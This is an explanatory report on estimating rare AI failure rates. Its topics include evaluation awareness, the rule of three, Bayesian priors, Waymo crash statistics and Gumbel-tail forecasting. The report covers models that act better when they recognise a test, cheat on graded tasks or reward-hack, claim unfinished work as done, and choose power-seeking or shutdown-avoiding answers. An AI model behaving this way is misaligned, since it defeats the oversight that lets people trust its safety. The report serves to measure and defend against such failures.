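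The judge in that test was GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 does not. The test also used only sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. Files are easier for the office firm to reproduce, because it can restore a copy of a customer's folders from before the session and let the agent delete anything in that copy. Mail is harder, because if the agent writes to a colleague to ask whether a folder is still needed, the firm has to simulate the colleague's reply.

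### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

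Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. In the version of this test that Williams and colleagues report, they were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors were much larger than the average, however. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 11.

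For the six categories closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little such use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outside auditor of the office agent would learn very little about deletions from WildChat.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either, and without it the forecasts for misaligned behaviour became somewhat worse. They were especially bad for cases where a model hides its own uncertainty. Outsiders can also check a company's results by working inside it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which staff from Transluce, an outside research group, will work at OpenAI for six weeks and assess how well its alignment evaluations capture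 models' behaviour. Such a check would be useful because OpenAI measured almost all the results above on its own models with its own graders.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. All nine models classified too many transcripts as tests.

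Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all on GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Standard evaluations |
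|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The signs of a standard test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model. By all three measures, replayed conversations look about as natural as real ones.

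In these simulations, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the model does not realise it is being tested. OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment is more cautious, saying that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a simulation even when the task is real.

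Models also seem to be growing more aware of being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the low figures in the second and third rows of the table are minimums.

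### Why the bias can run either way

A common worry is that a model behaves well because it knows someone is watching. Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, may do this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested it in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. It took the improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also appeared to cheat very little on most of peralice's other temptation tests, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

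OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, mentioned earlier, found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked at what agents do when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models studied did worse in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gaps at between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

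The models said in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But recognising the test apparently did not in itself affect their success. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, success did not change significantly. When they stated what the evaluation measured, success rose substantially if the stated purpose was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong.

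The wrong guesses help to explain this. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, but some models guessed that it measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent. A model that believes this will presumably ignore a genuine warning because it thinks the warning was planted. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when the model guessed the purpose correctly and 22.8% when it guessed the opposite. The authors caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

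Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it helped when told in the prompt that its work would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. A test that looked like a graded task would have made this model seem far more dangerous to ordinary users than it was.

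The office firm therefore cannot fix its results with a standard correction for evaluation awareness. Suppose its agent deletes protected files in 2% of staged situations. The real rate in such situations is higher if the agent was careful because it recognised the test, but may be lower if it thought the test was of how thoroughly it could clean up. The firm can at least check how much the agent's view of the exercise affects the result by running the same situations three times, once unchanged, once with a line saying that this is a test, and once with a line stating the test's purpose. If the rate varies widely between runs, the 2% mostly reflects what the agent thought the exercise was for.

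A test with this problem may still rank models correctly. In OpenAI's comparison, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The firm could use the staged situations to choose between two versions of its agent, then use the pilot or a replay of real sessions to estimate how often the chosen version will fail.

### What a realistic trial still misses

Replaying real conversations does not make rare failures more frequent, so a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably still miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. A later section explains the method.

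Failures of an unknown kind are harder still, because the audit has to detect them. The ceiling of about 0.003% on new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a sample of roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Behaviour at that rate would appear in about 20 of them, and the calculation assumes that the audit never misses anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin. The audit would have caught the browser trick before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it when they ran the check.

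Skewed sampling will not help if the new system can do something the old one could not. Suppose the launch version of the office agent can merge duplicate folders, which the pilot version could not. No pilot user asked for a merge, so the firm could replay all 10,000 sessions without seeing a merge go wrong. It would have to stage merges in test accounts, then give the feature to a few real offices to learn how often people use it and on which folders.

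## What few or no observed failures can show

Suppose the office pilot is a fair sample of the launch and the grader makes no mistakes, so chance is the only source of error. The firm can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from its 10,000 clean sessions.

### The rule of three

The chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)^n, as before, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

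(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a pilot of 10,000 sessions has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.02995%, or about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, fewer than 1 in 20 such pilots would have no failures.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the earlier approximation, e^(−pn), equals 0.05 when pn is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster in their own use of a procedure. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

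A bound of 3 in 10,000 allows 3,000 deletions a month after launch, and the firm decided that it could put right 10. To show that the rate is below some limit, the firm needs about 3 divided by that limit in clean sessions:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time at 10 million sessions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 22 hours |
| 1 in 1 million (tolerable rate for deletions) | 3 million | 9 days |
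| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 months |
| 1 in 12 billion (tolerable rate for losing an archive) | 36 billion | 300 years |

The pilot is therefore 300 times too small for the limit on deletions, and no trial could be large enough for the limit on archives. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would make every trial about 50% longer, because the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.6.

Even a trial of 3 million sessions would reject many acceptable agents. An agent that deletes data in 1 in 2 million sessions has half the failure rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 3 million sessions without a deletion. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 60 million.

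### One or two failures

A trial that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good agent. The bound is then the failure rate at which a trial would have only a 5% chance of producing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. If m is the expected number of failures, pn, the chance of at most one failure is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. The chance of at most two is e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% when m is 6.30.

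| Deletions seen | Upper bound | Monthly deletions allowed after a 10,000-session pilot | Sessions needed to rule out 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,750 | 7.75 million |

The firm could run 6.3 million sessions and accept the agent if it saw no more than two deletions. An agent with a rate of 1 in 2 million would pass 39% of the time. The firm has to choose the length and the number in advance, because extending a trial after each failure until the bound looks acceptable makes the 95% untrue. (A later section deals with repeated looks at accumulating data.)

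After a deletion, the team will probably repair the fault and argue that the failure no longer counts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure, so the firm should start counting again from zero.

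Repairs also improve reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up and get repaired first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures.

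Measuring a rate takes much more data than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples. A trial of that size would contain about 100 failures.

Upper bounds also mislead when people add them up or compare them. Suppose the agent can lose an archive in ten ways, and none of them occurs in the pilot's 10,000 sessions. The ten separate bounds of 3 in 10,000 add up to 30 in 10,000, but the bound for all ten together is still 3 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way and for making comparisons between options incoherent. For example, a new version with 1,000 clean sessions has a bound of 3 in 1,000, while an old version with one deletion in 10,000 sessions has a bound of 4.74 in 10,000. The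 new version looks about six times worse because the firm has tested it less.

### When the same users supply many sessions

All these bounds assume independent sessions. If the 10,000 sessions came from 200 users with 50 sessions each, a user's sessions would share the same folders, permissions and habits. Statisticians describe the resemblance by a within-user correlation, ρ. For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means that once a user has lost data in one session, each of that user's other sessions has about a 10% chance of a deletion too. With k sessions per user, the effective sample size is

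effective sessions = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the pilot gives about as much information as 1,700 independent sessions. The bound rises to almost 1.8 in 1,000.

| Within-user correlation | Effective sessions | Monthly deletions allowed by a clean pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,700 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 17,700 |
| 1 | 200 | 150,000 |

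In the last row, either all of a user's sessions fail or none do, so the trial is equivalent to testing 200 users once each. The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for the chance of seeing no failures. It still works well for the first section's example, in which 20 offices ran 500 sessions each and the correlation was about 0.01. It gives 1,670 effective sessions and a 98% chance of a pilot with no failures, which matches the direct calculation. A small correlation within large offices can reduce the number of effective sessions as much as a large correlation within each user's sessions.

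If none of the 200 users in the pilot has a deletion, the data cannot show whether deletions would be spread over many users or concentrated on one, and so cannot show which row applies. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat as unknown both the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails given that the previous run failed. A trial without failures gives no direct evidence about the second chance, because no run follows a failure. They therefore have the assessor state beforehand how confident he or she is that runs depend on one another.

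The firm can look for clustering in other data, such as the attempts that a safeguard blocked. If 30 blocked deletions came from three users, it should assume that failures are highly correlated within users. Failures can also cluster by task. When Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in a school mathematics problem, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. If most failures in office work came from a similarly specific detail, a pilot whose tasks never included that detail would miss them, however many sessions it ran.

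Recruiting more people helps more than running more sessions with the same people. With 2,000 users and five sessions each, a correlation of 0.1 between a user's sessions would leave about 7,100 effective sessions. With only five sessions per user, the firm would learn less about faults that appear only after weeks of use, so it may want some long-term users as well. Faults shared by every copy of the model are a separate problem, covered in a later section.

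### The chance of a clean month

The manager who approves the launch may prefer to know the probability of a month without a deletion, which an upper bound cannot give. Calculating it requires a prior, the probability assigned to each failure rate before the pilot. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior for each rate by the chance of a clean pilot at that rate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each rate after the pilot.

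The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N clean sessions, the weight on each rate is proportional to (1 − p)^N. To find the chance that the next M sessions are also clean, one averages (1 − p)^M over those weights. The integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1), so the answer is 1/(N + M + 1) divided by 1/(N + 1):

chance that the next M sessions are clean = (N + 1) / (N + M + 1)

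After 10,000 clean sessions, there is about an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean. The chance that all 10 million sessions in the planned month will be clean is 0.1%.

A uniform prior may look neutral, but it makes the agent as likely to delete data in more than half of its sessions as in fewer than half, which nobody believes. Other priors give different answers:

| Prior | 95% upper bound after the pilot | Next 10,000 sessions clean | Next month clean |
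|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, with more weight near zero | 1.9 in 10,000 | 71% | 3% |
| Equivalent to 1 million earlier clean sessions | 3.0 in 1 million | 99% | 9% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are standard ways to represent ignorance, yet their forecasts for the month differ by a factor of about 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because such priors can conflict, analysts should use whatever real information they have. It also recommends candid estimates over conservative ones, because cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations.

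A clean pilot is informative, but it is easy to overstate how much it shows. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent never deletes data without permission, and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all possible rates. After the clean pilot, the formula gives a 99.99% chance of a clean month. Most of the rates in the uniform half were implausibly high, so the pilot has ruled out almost all of them and left the engineer nearly certain that the agent is perfect. Yet an agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced a clean pilot 90% of the time. The engineer's confidence comes from the choice to spread the second 50% uniformly, which was made without knowing how likely each rate was.

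### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes the danger of using an unjustified prior to assess driverless cars. Such a prior may do no harm when there is plenty of data, but with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior that they can defend. Many complete priors will agree with that part, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

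In the office case, the firm might be able to defend a single claim, that there is a 50% chance that the agent's failure rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. It wants to know how confident it can be that the rate is within the tolerable 1 in 1 million. The least favourable prior puts the good 50% exactly at 1 in 10 million, the worst rate that the claim allows. It puts the other 50% just above 1 in 1 million, because an unacceptable agent with that rate is the hardest to expose. With θ for the prior confidence (here 50%), g for 1 in 10 million and t for 1 in 1 million,

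confidence after n clean sessions = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n]

The 10,000-session pilot raised the firm's confidence from 50% to 50.2%. Reaching 95% would take about 3.3 million clean sessions, slightly more than the rule of three requires. If the firm could defend a prior confidence of 90%, it would need about 830,000 clean sessions, and at 94% about 214,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that high prior confidence can reduce the testing a driverless car needs to a feasible amount. But most of the final 95% would then come from the prior, so a reviewer should spend more time on the argument for that prior than on the pilot.

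### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began to rely on software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than 10 copies.

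One way round the problem that they examine is to find and repair faults, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

Another way is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test whether the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence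 would estimate a joint rate over 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The office firm would make the same mistake if it multiplied the agent's failure rate by the backup's. If the agent deletes an archive in 1 of every 1 million sessions and the backup fails 1 time in 20,000, the product is 1 in 20 billion, which is within the limit. But if a misconfigured permission lets the agent also delete the backup in 1 of every 1,000 archive losses, the real rate is at least 1 in 1 billion, 12 times the limit. No affordable trial would reveal this, but an engineer checking the permissions might.

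Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees a system run without failure for some time can give it an even chance of lasting that long again, so it would take a billion hours of failure-free observation to expect a billion more. In their example, an observer who accepts a system as good for a million hours after a test of only a thousand must have given it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began, which means the test contributes almost nothing.

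A developer's experience with similar systems, use of known methods and analysis of the design can all inform the prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but expect only a modest gain from it. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, and one starts from ignorance about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give the office firm its 90%. But a success here means an agent whose true failure rate is at most one in 10 million sessions, and showing this for all eight would take 30 million clean sessions per agent.

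A clean safety record is harder to use after a model is updated, because it describes the earlier version. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that safe operation before a change counts towards safety after it. They have to assume that the change is an improvement, which is a strong assumption for a language model with new training, given that GPT-5.4 invented facts more often than GPT-5.2.

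Cheap computing has weakened one part of Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument. They allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in use, and an office agent is such a system. With 1,000 simulated copies running 10-minute sessions round the clock, 3 million sessions would take about three weeks, though the 36 billion for archives would still take almost 700 years. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They thought the main doubts were then about the test environment and the means of judging the output. For the office firm, these are its copied folders and its grader.

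Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who cited them for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest failure rate engineers can justifiably claim depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They rejected giving up on numbers, as some engineers had done, and wanted engineers to state how confident they are in each claim.

Their 1993 paper recommends designing the system around a program so that the program doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. A backup that the agent cannot reach gives the archives this kind of separate protection.

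### Driverless cars: 275 million miles

The best-known use of the rule of three concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

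The estimate still has critics and defenders. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's view that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor how people use it changes.

The mileage is now within reach. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is more than enough to assess its rate of serious crashes. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 3 such crashes, against an expected 58. By the bound for three failures, the true rate is at most about 13% of the human rate, provided that the human benchmark is right.

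Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is weaker for Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over the 67.1 million miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so a record of zero is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. Over its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, they would have had only about 2. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles in Atlanta, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there is compatible with driving no better than people do.

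The death rate alone is even harder to establish. Waymo's comparison pools deaths with serious injuries, and the company does not yet have enough miles to separate them, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even if there were no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. To bring the bound down to the benchmark, the fleet would need 435 million miles with one fatal crash, or 578 million with two. The benchmark is also a poor match, because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways.

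An outside study with less data supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in four cities and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The researchers first had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have told the police about, and they counted only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. A looser or stricter definition would have changed the crash rate considerably.

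These miles cannot show how safe the cars would be on roads they have not driven. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Their software has presumably also changed as the miles accumulated, so the total reflects a series of versions more than the current one.

Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would pass 435 million in about ten more months. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds, because Waymo collected this evidence by carrying paying passengers, which was too late to support the decision to deploy.

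## Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The bounds so far use only whether each session had a deletion, so they treat all clean sessions alike. But some of the pilot's clean sessions probably came much closer to a deletion than others. If the firm could measure how close each one came, it would have thousands of measurements instead of just a count of zero deletions.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can cause a failure in one run and not in another. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure when the model answers it once. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including jailbreaks that the model usually refuses. For the office agent, a query corresponds to the request that opens a session, together with the user's folders at that moment.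 The firm could restore a copy of the folders, run the same request 1,000 times and count the deletions. If there were two, the request's elicitation probability would be about 0.002, even though nothing was deleted in the user's own session.

Much of the risk in a launch comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A launch has more queries than a trial, so its riskiest query is likely to be riskier than the trial's. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, and they extrapolate this rise using their Gumbel-tail method.

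### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that 1 query in n reaches or exceeds. In a trial of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability estimates Q(100), and the highest estimates Q(1,000). For a launch with 100,000 queries, the firm needs Q(100,000), which the trial is too small to estimate directly.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

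score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and 1 in 2 becomes 0.37. As the probability approaches 1, the score grows without limit, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability below 1.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the form called Gumbel. In that case, the share of queries above a given score s falls exponentially once s is high enough, and the logarithm of the share follows a straight line:

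log(share of queries above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score. The method estimates a and b by an ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the trial.

To extrapolate, let s be the score that 1 query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, and its logarithm is −log n, so

−log n = a × s + b

s = −(log n + b) / a

The paper has log n − b in the last line, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, use the correct sign in their analysis of the method. Converting the score back to a probability gives

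−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, which is below 1 because a is negative.

Jones and colleagues support the choice of a Gumbel form with an analogy. The logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Searching through more queries for the highest elicitation probability is a little like training for longer, so a similar line might appear. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

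### A worked example

Suppose the firm takes 1,000 requests at random from its pilot and measures their elicitation probabilities. The top 1% reach 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% (a single request) reaches 1 in 10,000. All 1,000 sessions would almost certainly be clean. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in the number of requests. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecasts are:

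| Number of requests | −log p (base 10) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 10 million | 0.79 | 0.16 |

In natural logarithms, the line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The sign printed in the paper would give a forecast of 0.99 for 10,000 requests instead of 0.002.

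Two points can only illustrate the fit, since a straight line passes through any two points. With ten, the firm can see whether they line up, but the forecast is still sensitive to the highest point. In the two-point version, if the top request's elicitation probability were about three times as high (10^−3.5), the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 0.064. If it were about a third as high, the forecast would be 0.003. A different random sample of 1,000 requests could easily produce a change of this size.

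### Three forecasts from one line

The table gives the worst-query risk, the first of Jones and colleagues' three forecasts. This is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It matters most when someone can find the worst query and use it repeatedly, as with a jailbreak shared online.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. One finds it by reading the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share. In the example, about 1 request in 2.6 million would lead to a deletion at least 10% of the time, so a month of 10 million sessions would include about four such requests. If a user retries one of these requests, or a colleague copies it, the chance of another deletion is at least 10%.

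The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the trial's own values for common queries and values from the line for rarer ones. For 100,000 sessions in the example, the aggregate risk is about 12%, although the worst request has an elicitation probability of 1.7%, because many requests with lower probabilities add up. In their tests, the aggregate risk could also be high when no single query was especially dangerous.

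Averaging the elicitation probabilities along the same line gives a forecast of about 1.3 failures per million sessions, or 13 deletions a month, slightly more than the 10 the firm decided it could put right. About nine-tenths of that forecast comes from requests rarer than 1 in 1,000, whose elicitation probabilities the firm extrapolated rather than measured, so the forecast depends on the line staying straight. The rule of three doesn't need that assumption, but its bound is too loose to be useful here, because 1,000 clean sessions are compatible with up to 30,000 deletions a month.

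### How the forecasts performed

For their main test, Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract the answer to each. They split the queries into trials of 100, 500 or 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from each trial with what happened in its deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had made them.

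As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the trial, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. Most scores come from ordinary queries, so the ordinary queries largely determine this curve, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the riskiest ten. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
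|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful instructions | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of any failure, trial of 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Accuracy improved with larger trials, and Jones and colleagues report that 86% of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

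The average error was a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities in this test were so small that an error of that size would not matter. A model might have one chance in 10^30 of producing a particular harmful sentence, and a developer would not care whether the forecast was 10^−30 or 10^−28. The researchers chose a fixed sentence because they could compute its probability in a single pass through the model, without sampling any answers. However, this probability leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. The office firm would have the same problem if it computed the probability of one particular delete command, because an agent can remove a folder with many different commands.

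A smaller test came closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 answers (sometimes 500) from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per substance and counted answers containing a key term. Worst-query forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. Sampling can't easily reach the very low probabilities, though. An elicitation probability of 1 in a million produces one failure in a million runs, so measuring the example's 1,000 requests this way would take billions of runs. (The next section covers cheaper ways to measure small elicitation probabilities.)

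The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They tested the same model under these prompts with multiple-choice questions that included a misaligned answer, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no prompt in the trial had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, both errors were larger and the gap between them was smaller, at 0.14 and 0.18. The model may also behave differently in real tasks than in multiple-choice tests.

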